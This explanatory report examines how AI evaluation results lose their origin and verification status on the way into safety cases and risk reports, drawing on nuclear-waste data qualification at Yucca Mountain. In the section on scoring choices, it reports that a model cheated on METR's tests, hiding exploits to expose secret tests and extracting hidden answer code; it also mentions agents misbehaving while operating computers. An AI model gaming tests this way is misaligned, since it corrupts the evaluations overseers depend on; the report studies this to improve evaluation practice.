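# Tracking the origin and verification status of evaluation results in AI safety cases

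## What provenance and qualification mean for an evaluation result

Developers of AI systems test their models before and after release, and use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell. An evaluation result is the outcome of such a test, such as the share of hacking exercises a model completed or the number of times it tried to switch off a monitor. The people who decide on a release rarely watch the test. They read a report by people who worked from a summary, which someone else computed from the output of a program that ran the model a few hundred times. This is a chained analysis, a series of analyses in which each uses the output of the previous one, and everyone involved has to trust something they haven't checked themselves.

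A result's provenance and qualification help later readers decide how much to trust it. Provenance is the record of where the result came from: who ran what, on which system, with which settings, and what anyone has done to the output since. Qualification is the documented act of checking a result and accepting it for a stated use. A result that has passed this check is called a qualified result, a term from nuclear engineering. An unqualified result may be correct, but nobody has yet checked it and accepted it for that use.

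### Safety cases and risk reports

Evaluation results can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, car making and healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to extend them to the most capable AI models, starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

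In a risk report, a developer states its judgement of a system's risks and gives the evidence for it. The leading example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. In version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is to cover how Anthropic's models might cause catastrophe, the results of capability and alignment evaluations (its own and, where appropriate, outsiders'), the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal specialists draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects deployment. Anthropic has since revised the policy, reaching version 3.4 in July.

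These reports now matter more than a test score used to. GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The October 2024 revision replaced prespecified evaluations with an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the dangerous levels, and version 3.0 relies still more on argument and less on fixed lists of controls. A fixed test with a fixed pass mark needs little interpretation, but an argument can draw on any result its author finds relevant, so readers need to know what sort of result each one is.

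OpenAI moved in the same direction after a summer of incidents with its own agents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, but doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Several senior leaders would review the document, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines do not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

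### From run log to risk report

An invented example shows the route more clearly than the documented cases of lost status. Suppose a developer wants to know how well a new model does machine-learning research on its own. The team picks a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training, and has it attempt 40 tasks five times each, for a total of 200 runs. The team uses a harness, which is software that prompts the model, gives it tools and scores its output.

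**The run log** records every prompt, tool call and reply. If the team was careful, it also records the checkpoint, the harness version and the limits on time and computing. It is the fullest record of the test anyone will have, but it usually omits the reason for choosing those limits and any earlier rounds the team discarded. People can also alter a log afterwards. OpenAI's September guidelines advise keeping agent transcripts in write-once storage. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, explains that this would prevent accidental edits and give investigators a reliable record. OpenAI's advice was meant for training runs and incidents, but the logs behind a safety claim need the same protection.

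**Per-task scores** record each run as a pass or a fail, without the transcript that shows why. If eight of the 200 runs crashed because a machine ran out of memory, the harness counts them as failures, just like wrong answers. A model that solved the task and a model that stumbled on the answer file both get a 1. The grader's identity tends to be lost too, which matters when the grader is itself an AI model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to find every downstream use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use as a grader, but they can't do that from pass/fail scores alone.

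**The headline score** is the average. Our invented model passed 62 of 200 runs, or 31%. Excluding the crashes makes it 62 of 192, or 32.3%, but a reader who sees only "31%" cannot tell that someone had to choose whether to count them. Averaging also hides the spread across tasks. A model that solved twelve tasks at every attempt and almost nothing else could get the same score as one that passed every task once or twice, though the two would be very different research assistants.

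The spread also affects the error bar. If all 200 runs are independent, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 200), about 3.3 percentage points. If the five attempts at a task nearly always have the same outcome, the team has closer to 40 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 40), about 7.3 points. Nobody can tell from the headline result alone which standard error is more accurate.

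**A combined index or risk model** comes next. Suppose the developer's index gives half its weight to the research score (0.31). Another 30% goes to a coding score of 0.44, which an independent laboratory measured on an earlier checkpoint, and the last 20% goes to a planning score of 0.20, which is one employee's estimate. The index is then

0.5 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.327.

All three numbers are direct inputs, meaning that someone computes or argues a conclusion from them rather than citing them for background. The research score is a first-party result because the model's developer produced it, and the coding score is a third-party result because an independent body produced it. The index doesn't show this difference. It combines a measurement, a measurement of a different checkpoint and a guess into one number with three decimal places.

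Software could keep qualified and unqualified results apart using status tags, propagation rules and gates, which a plain spreadsheet lacks. A status tag is a machine-readable label that travels with a result and records its qualification status. To tag an index computed from several results, the developer also needs a propagation rule, which determines the status of an output from the statuses of its inputs. The developer can also add a gate, which stops a result or report from going forward unless stated conditions hold.

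**Comparison with a threshold** turns the index into a yes or a no. If the threshold is 0.40, an index of 0.327 falls below it, but the answer doesn't show the size of the margin or how easily a different guess could erase it. If the employee had guessed 0.57 for planning, the index would have been 0.401 and the answer would have changed.

Real thresholds are harder to compare with a score, because developers often define them in units that no test produces. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Somebody has to judge what 31% on 40 tasks implies about years of progress, and that judgement is an input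 that needs a record as much as the score does.

The risk report might contain the sentence "Our evaluations indicate that the model remains below the threshold for automated research." The crashed runs, the old checkpoint and the guess are recorded four documents earlier. Legitimate editing can remove more detail. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification for the grouping, so a statement about several models may be based on runs of only one. It may also redact material for legal, commercial, privacy and public-safety reasons. If the redactions would prevent an outsider from meaningfully assessing the conclusions, and the report covers a model past the research threshold just described, version 3.0 requires at least one external reviewer to see a nearly complete copy, while other readers see only the redacted one.

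### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, an evaluation result serves as evidence. A common scheme divides the case into claims, arguments and evidence, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines all three. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something, such as "the model cannot do the work of a research team". Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes facts that readers can trust and that lead directly to the claim. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In the invented example, the argument might be that a model able to do a research team's work would pass most of these tasks, the developers tried hard to get the best out of this model, and it passed 31%.

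That definition of evidence requires the facts to be trustworthy, so an unqualified result is, strictly, only a candidate for evidence. Lee and colleagues propose a tool called a "Validator" for part of the checking. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use it to examine a safety case for completeness and consistency and to verify that its evidence is authentic. Authenticity is a matter of provenance, though, and an authentic result can still be a poor reason to believe the claim it is meant to support.

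Authors can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The omission matters because the argument is where an author has to explain why the test bears on the claim. Without it, readers supply their own explanation, which is usually generous.

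They also insist that a safety case should last from the start of development until the system's retirement. So the person relying on a result may never have met the people who ran the test. The system may also have changed since then. Lee and colleagues note that when companies build on someone else's model, the supplier may update it outside their control. A result that doesn't identify the checkpoint tested may therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

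### Four questions about one result

Someone who asks whether an evaluation result is "reliable" could be asking any of four questions. Each requires different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

| Question | What would answer it | How the invented 31% could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? (provenance) | Run log, checkpoint, harness version, history of later changes | Nobody can say which checkpoint the team ran |
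| Did anyone check it? (qualification) | A documented check and acceptance for a stated use | No second person looked at the crashed runs |
| Does the test measure what it claims to? (validity) | Evidence about the test itself, such as whether scores track performance in real work | The tasks reward recall of published code |
| Does the result suit this use? (fitness for use) | A comparison of the test conditions with the decision at hand | The company plans to release a later checkpoint with better tools |

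Qualification overlaps with the last two rows. Because it means accepting a result for a stated use, a thorough reviewer will also ask about validity and fitness, but a narrower reviewer may confirm only that the harness ran properly and the arithmetic is right. After one team accepts a result for one purpose, another team may also report it as "qualified" without stating that purpose.

An evaluation result can be well documented and independently repeated, yet the evaluation can still miss ways a model fails in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Suppose those evaluations had complete logs for every run, and a second team had repeated the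 runs and signed off on the scores. The results would have passed on provenance and, at least in the narrow sense, on qualification, but the failures would still have happened.

The longer a persistent model works, the more opportunities it has to take unwanted actions. A test whose tasks end too early will miss part of the model's tendency to take such actions, which limits the test's validity. Fitness for use depended on the decision, which was whether to let employees run this model on long jobs. The same scores might have been good enough for an assistant that answers within a minute. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real deployment, and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that better performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is the developer's own account, but it is the right kind of evidence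 for validity, and an audit of the old logs could not have produced it.

Designers of records for evaluation results can adopt or combine four views of what a record should do. The strictest is that only qualified results may be used as direct inputs to a safety conclusion. A more inclusive view is that the record should hold every result, checked or unchecked, and make the gaps as easy to see as the scores. A third is that a result's verification status depends on the claim it is used to support, so the same score of 31% might be good enough for one claim in a report and useless for the next. The fourth is that outsiders should confer the status. OpenAI has partly enabled this by giving four independent assessors access to its checkpoints and evaluation data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

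## How results lose their status on the way to a risk report

All four views assume that a result still has its history attached when somebody uses it, but often it doesn't. People sometimes relabel unchecked data as checked, as happened at Yucca Mountain, the proposed American nuclear-waste repository. The seven failures below can happen without anything that blatant, when someone copies a number into a new document and leaves out a setting, a choice or a later correction that the next reader needs.

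The documented examples come from launch announcements, outside evaluations and forecasts, not from finished safety cases. In these examples, missing labels demonstrably harmed only news stories and forecasts, but risk reports draw on the same kinds of numbers.

### The harness goes missing

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, shows how much the choice of harness can matter. The foundation that runs it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The standard one offers every model the same minimal interface and lets it decide which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, including these:

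| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at full effort. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels, so quoting only the scores leaves out both the harness and the effort level.

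OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Only a footnote mentions that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about Sol. The launch table compared Astra with those settings on to Sol with them off.

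TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without the caveat that the scores came from different harnesses. It also admits that a follow-up article described human parity on the same basis. Those figures make Astra's score look about thirteen times Sol's, but on the standard harness it was about eight times.

A safety case could also make the opposite error and treat 62.7% as the most that customers can get out of Astra. That would be a serious underestimate, because the adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can switch on. A tag such as `harness: Provider Adapter; effort: high` would have exposed the mismatch, especially if software blocked comparisons between scores with different harness fields. ARC Prize has promised to list both conditions on its leaderboard and label them clearly.

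### A scoring choice disappears

A grader sometimes has to decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. For instance, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

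Suppose a model attempts a task six times, solves it honestly once, fails twice and cheats three times. If the cheating runs count as failures, it succeeded in one run out of six (17%). If they count as successes, it managed four out of six (67%). If the grader throws them away, it managed one out of three (33%), and a model that had cheated every time would leave no data on that task at all. Across METR's whole set of tasks, the same choice gave these results for Sol:

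| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating is counted as success, the estimate is more than twenty times longer.

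METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend in AI capabilities. The harm here is hypothetical because METR reported the scoring choice with the figures.

Time horizons are used directly in conclusions about risk. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, to be a low-risk improvement, it cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Someone writing the same line for Sol would naturally put "11.3 hours" and could easily leave out the status attached to that figure.

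The tag should include the rule, the number of runs it affected and the estimates under the other rules. It should also record how the testers found the cheating, because a different team might catch a different set of runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff all flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

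### The result describes another system

People use a checkpoint together with the safeguards, instructions and settings around it. A score that is accurate for one combination can be wrong for the one on sale. TNW recounts that in 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing results for its Llama 4 models that came from an internal build instead of the public one, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged them.

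In a smaller case after Astra's launch, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that Sol's score on a test of exploiting recently discovered software flaws had changed from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially. OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reverting the change.

Safeguards can matter more than reasoning levels. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of how often a model misbehaves while operating a computer, Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases by itself and in 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an action. Astra's figures were 2.4% and 1.8%. Astra misbehaved about a ninth as often as Sol without the safeguard, and somewhat under half as often with it. Both comparisons are sound, but a risk report that doesn't specify which one it uses could make the new model look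 like a much bigger improvement than customers will see.

OpenAI also ran Astra's main exploit tests without production safeguards, and the model scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench. That score is the right one for judging how much damage Astra could do if someone got around the safeguards. It is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can do today, because the public version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Treating the unprotected score as a measure of customer access is less dangerous than treating a low score from a model that was refusing to help as evidence that it doesn't know how.

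In at least one row of OpenAI's table, the score listed for one model includes answers from another. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Claude Fable 5.1 refused, so Fable's 58.1% includes an unstated share of Opus's answers.

None of these scores has been shown to invalidate a safety conclusion. A tag can catch the problem only if it records the checkpoint, effort level, active safeguards and any fallback model. METR does a minimal version of this on its public chart by listing one model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)". METR had access to both Sol's final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, so the tag on a Sol result should identify which one produced it.

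### First-party and third-party scores get pooled

OpenAI's launch table also puts scores from different sources side by side. Among its figures for Claude Opus 5, the 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, comes from the benchmark's authors. The 82.1% on BenchCAD, a design test, reflects three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its own documentation. OpenAI itself produced the 56.4% on HealthBench Professional. A reader who averaged the three for a quick summary would get 69.6%, which combines an outsider's measurement, a score on a modified test and a competitor's measurement.

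OpenAI discloses these origins in footnotes, but people who paste tables into spreadsheets rarely copy the footnotes. Here too, the harm is only possible. A citation of a published index can at least include a version number, as OpenAI's table does for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (v4.1.1). The number is necessary because TNW reports that Artificial Analysis replaced that version the next day with one that had harder tasks and more private tests.

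Pooling can also happen inside a conclusion. METR's judgement about Sol rests partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, although it looks like a third-party result because METR is independent of OpenAI and reached the judgement itself. After setting aside its own time-horizon estimates, METR named those scores as one of two supports for its judgement. A safety case that cited the judgement as outside confirmation of OpenAI's scores would partly be counting those scores twice.

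METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post under a non-disclosure agreement. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A single `third-party` label on the conclusion would hide the fact that METR made the judgement but OpenAI supplied some of the measurements. Each direct input needs its own origin field, and the conclusion should list the origins of all its direct and indirect inputs.

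### The test turns out to be faulty

A result can pass every check available at the time and lose its value later, when someone finds a mistake in the test. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

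Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project had used the benchmark in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which compared the pace of AI progress with the group's scenario *AI 2027*. The forecasters had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, and they called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. The audit's figures imply that about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. If all 82 rejected every correct answer, an honest and flawless programmer would score about 84%, just below the forecast. Some of the faulty problems probably accept some correct answers, so part of the shortfall is likely real, but the headline score isn't enough to determine how much. A published conclusion therefore relied on a faulty test, though the size of the resulting error is unknown.

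FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, needed a similar correction. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, released a corrected set in June 2026. OpenAI labels the row "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" in its results table and gives Astra's score as 97.6%. The opening of the same post omits the label and rounds the score to 98%. Readers who reach the table can see which version was used, but someone who reads only the opening could compare the 98% with a score from before June without realizing that the problem set had changed.

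METR found faults in its own tests as well. When it moved from the first version of its task suite to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to game or the scoring had errors (METR, 2026). It also added 73 tasks and changed its testing software. Estimates for individual models shifted by between −57% (a version of GPT-4) and +55% (GPT-5). These shifts reflect all of those changes together, so they don't measure the effect of the faulty tasks alone.

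Each result needs a record of the exact test version, including the list of tasks, and a status that can change. "Qualified" should mean qualified under a named version, so that if someone finds a fault, the result becomes unqualified again until someone reruns the test or rescores the result.

### The correction stays behind

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in the statistics behind its time horizons. The method fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task for a human, the model's estimated chance of success is

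p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is exactly one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to pick the h and β that made the observed results most likely. As METR (2026) explained on March 20, its software had instead been maximising

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

The extra term penalised steep curves and made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which raised the estimates for strong models, whose horizons lie near the longest tasks in the suite. Estimates for weak models tended to shrink. On March 3 METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty irrelevant, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell about 17%, from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The February projections in *AGI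 Progress Journal*, a personal blog, had used the 14.5-hour figure (akimakimov, 2026).

METR's update log records the event in one line, which doesn't give the size of the change. The January post's table still gives the old values, including 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and has no note about the correction. People had already built on those values:

- The AI Futures Project's February grading predates the fix. It found METR's 80% time horizon (the same measure at a success rate of 80%) growing at 1.04 times the pace of *AI 2027*.
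- *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast subtitled "Now 10x/Year", took its growth rate from the January release and found it suggestive of a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.
- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared in April, after the fix. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 was one of several reasons why Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update doesn't state whether its data include the correction.
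- Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a METR employee, gives Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. That matches the corrected value.

So there is one clear case of the correction getting through, and its author works at METR. No record shows that anyone redid the calculations for the others.

If time horizons double every four months, cutting them by 20% delays any given horizon by about 1.3 months, far less than Kokotajlo's shift of well over a year. The effect on the growth rate could matter more. The January table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 for Opus 4.5, or 2.4 doublings. Cutting only the later figure by 20% leaves 2.1 doublings in the same period, so each takes about 15% longer, and the resulting delay accumulates over several years of extrapolation.

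The effect is harder to guess for 80% horizons. The mistake had lowered them for all models, especially earlier ones, so the fix raises the horizons of recent models but probably lowers the growth rate. The mistake may have harmed the forecasts, but no harm has been documented. The Planned Obsolescence author still raised a year-end forecast from 24 hours to over 100 hours using the corrected number.

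The AI Futures Project made an error of its own that would have mattered more, in its original graph of *AI 2027*'s predicted time horizons. Against that graph, reality was moving at 0.66 times the predicted pace, which makes the forecast look much too fast. The project got 1.04 using a correct trajectory, so the forecast was about right on that measure. The project reported both figures, but anyone grading the forecast from an old copy of the graph would get the wrong one.

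A tag with the version of the analysis code and the date of the last correction would show which forecasts used the old fit. Software is also needed to find every document that used a withdrawn value.

### The disputed data under METR's horizons

Fixing the curve did not change the human times that METR's horizons depend on. In *Against the METR graph*, an article for Transformer, Witkin argues that those times are too weak to support any meaningful conclusion. He estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people in its staff's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slowness, and offered a speed bonus only to the fastest. On real issues from METR's code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired participants. Witkin adds that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times, and that models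 may have seen many of the tasks in training.

METR gave Witkin no comment before publication. The closest it has come to a reply is a January post (METR, 2026) in which a main author on the original study answers criticisms in general. He concedes that many people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons, that he has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. He still stands by the trend, arguing that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a sizeable error in the human completion times would barely change how fast the horizon doubles. But he passes on a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks have no human times, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and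 estimated the rest.

In its March post, METR confirms one part of the criticism, that the intervals omit noise in the task lengths. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that adjusting for this noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, which is more than the regularization fix lowered it. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, which suggests that leaked answers were not driving the results in general. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the larger drop came from a few tasks on which this model did unusually well.

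METR's defence works better for forecasters than for people writing safety cases. A forecaster mostly needs the slope of the trend, which doesn't change if every human time is too long by the same factor. Someone comparing one model with a fixed threshold needs the absolute length of the horizon, which is what METR is least sure of. If each task were labelled to show whether METR had timed people on it or estimated its length, people writing safety cases could see how much of a particular horizon came from estimates.

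### The grader is related to the model

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' work, because human graders are slow and expensive. But a grader may miss the same errors as the model it grades, or give higher scores to answers written in its own style. Both problems seem more likely when the two models come from the same developer.

OpenAI graded the Claude models on HealthBench Professional with its own GPT-5.4, which it says follows the benchmark's intended procedure. Astra scored 63.4% and the best Claude model scored 60.9%. The 2.5-point gap could come from a real difference in quality or from a grader that slightly favours the style of OpenAI's models, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone. The launch post names the grader only in a footnote to the Claude scores. No one has shown that GPT-5.4 is biased here, so any harm is speculative.

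Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, bears more directly on a safety decision. It estimates the share of the company's AI research led by its Claude models at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If they overstated Claude's contribution, the research would look more automated than it is, which might cause some unnecessary caution. Understating it would be worse, because the company could pass its threshold for automated research without noticing. If Anthropic changed the rating model between the two dates, that change could account for some of the rise. There is no documented case of the index leading to a mistaken conclusion about risk.

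The tag here should give the grader's name, version and developer, and how often it agreed with people on a sample both had graded. The agreement rate matters most, because a closely related grader that matches human experts 98% of the time may be more trustworthy than an unrelated one that nobody has tested.

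## The case for relying only on qualified results

A developer could avoid many of these failures by requiring every direct input to a safety conclusion to be a qualified result. Under this strict rule, anyone may still run an exploratory test or cite one for background. The most thorough trial of the rule was at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury spent nuclear fuel and needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

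The safety assessment there was a very large chained analysis. TRW Environmental Safety Systems' *Total System Performance Assessment for the Site Recommendation* (2000) projects how well the repository would contain its waste for ten thousand years. It describes the work as a pyramid, with measurements from the site and the laboratory at the base, and estimates where there are no data. Scientists use these to describe single processes, such as how water moves between rock and fractures. They turn the descriptions into equations, then computer models, and finally one model of the whole repository.

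Each model's output is an input to the next. An estimate of how much rain soaks into the mountain feeds a model of how much water drips into the tunnels, which feeds a model of how fast the waste containers corrode, and so on until the last model gives an annual radiation dose. The modellers simplify at every step, partly because their most detailed models are too big to run efficiently even on very large computers. The porosity of one piece of rock is one of a great many numbers that the final dose estimate depends on.

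### Why the regulator wanted every direct input checked

Most engineers eventually find out whether their assumptions were right. If a bridge designer assumes the wrong strength for a steel, a load test or a crack will probably reveal the error. Nobody can test a nuclear waste repository for ten thousand years, so most of the checking it ever gets will be of the inputs to its safety calculations.

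A bad input can go unnoticed. For example, a sorption coefficient describes how strongly rock holds on to a dissolved radioactive element. If the coefficient is ten times too high, a groundwater model will still run smoothly, but it will show the waste staying in place longer than it really would.

Taking numbers from published research doesn't solve this. Carter and Esh (2003), in *NRC Observation Audit Report No. OAR–03–04*, note that journal articles and conference papers often leave out details readers need to judge the method and the calibration. Both worked for the NRC and had just watched DOE audit the project's data.

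The NRC also had to deal with old data, because scientists had started studying possible sites before they had quality procedures that satisfied it. Tests began in 1976 at Hanford in Washington State, another candidate repository site, but DOE stopped most of its work there in the 1980s until it could put such procedures in place. Discarding years of measurements would have been wasteful if they were sound, so the NRC needed a way to accept them.

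The resulting requirement appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance Requirements Document* (1990), as amended in September 1991. If a licence application needed data collected outside an approved quality programme, the project had to qualify the data before using them. The amendment counts figures from journals, technical reports and conference proceedings as data, but exempts standard engineering codes and handbooks.

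### Four ways to qualify existing data

The method came from NUREG-1298, guidance on existing data that the NRC published in February 1988. *Requirements for Qualification of Existing Data Not Generated Under a QA Program*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory project procedure from December 1988, refers readers to that guidance and allows four ways to qualify existing data.

One is peer review, in which experts examine the data. DOE required these reviews to follow the NRC's *Peer Review for High Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* (NUREG-1297, 1988).

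Reviewers could also rely on corroborating data, meaning other existing measurements that supported the ones under review. They had to state and justify any inference they drew. Corroboration counted for more if it came from a well-run programme and from several independent data sets. DOE wanted their report to tabulate the corroborating data, explain how they related to the data under review, and name the reviewers.

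Confirmatory testing meant doing new work under the full quality programme. A laboratory could repeat the old test under the same conditions, or measure the same property with different equipment and methods.

Finally, someone could show that the old data came from a quality programme equivalent to the one the NRC required. DOE's 1991 amendment doesn't list this as a separate route, though it tells reviewers to consider how far the original work met the rules.

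The laboratory could combine routes for extra confidence, and every route except peer review also needed a technical review. Reviewers decided case by case how much corroboration or testing was enough. They also had to match their confidence in the data to its intended use and keep an auditable record of the reasons for the choice of route and the verdict.

Livermore lists 13 attributes for them to weigh, and all of them carry over to AI without much strain:

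| Attribute of the existing data | Possible counterpart for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Qualifications of the people who produced them | The team's experience with this kind of test |
| Adequacy of equipment and procedures | The harness, the tools, and the limits on time and computing |
| How well they show the property of interest | How closely the tasks resemble the work in the claim |
| Conditions of the measurement | Checkpoint, reasoning effort and active safeguards |
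| Reliability of the measurement controls | The grader's agreement with human scores |
| How far the work met the quality rules | Whether the team fixed its scoring rules before the runs |
| Earlier uses, and checks made for them | Earlier reports that relied on the score |
| Earlier professional reviews | Outside criticism of the test or the result |
| Extent and reliability of documentation | Complete transcripts and a record of discarded runs |
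| Corroborating or confirmatory results | Other tests of the same ability |
| Independent audits of the process | An outsider's inspection of the testing process |
| Importance to the safety case | Whether the conclusion would change without the score |
| Replication | A repeat of the test |

DOE's version has 12 factors and doesn't mention replication separately. Neither list sets a pass mark, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same data set.

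The importance attribute helps a reviewer decide where to spend effort. In the invented index from earlier, the employee's guess about planning had the smallest weight, but a higher guess could have pushed the index over the threshold, and the guess had less evidence behind it than either of the other two inputs. A reviewer with limited time should probably check that guess first.

### How the project kept track of status

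Each data set had a data tracking number, such as LL030607012251.065, which identified it wherever anyone used it. The project's Technical Data Management System stored the data with links to supporting records, a history of changes and a list of the reports and data sets that used each item. Voigt (2003), who led DOE's audit team and wrote up its findings, calls this database well constructed in *Report for Performance Based Audit OQAP-BSC-03-14 of Technical Product Inputs*.

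A form called a records road map pointed readers to the documents that showed how the data were collected and why they were good enough. A separate system listed every source in each report, with its status.

Authors often needed a direct input before anyone had finished checking it. They could mark it "to be verified" and carry on, and others could see that the check was outstanding. The project could hardly have worked without this practice. TRW revised its assessment in December 2000 partly because supporting documents had since been finished, so some documents lower in the pyramid were incomplete when the first version of the assessment at the top came out.

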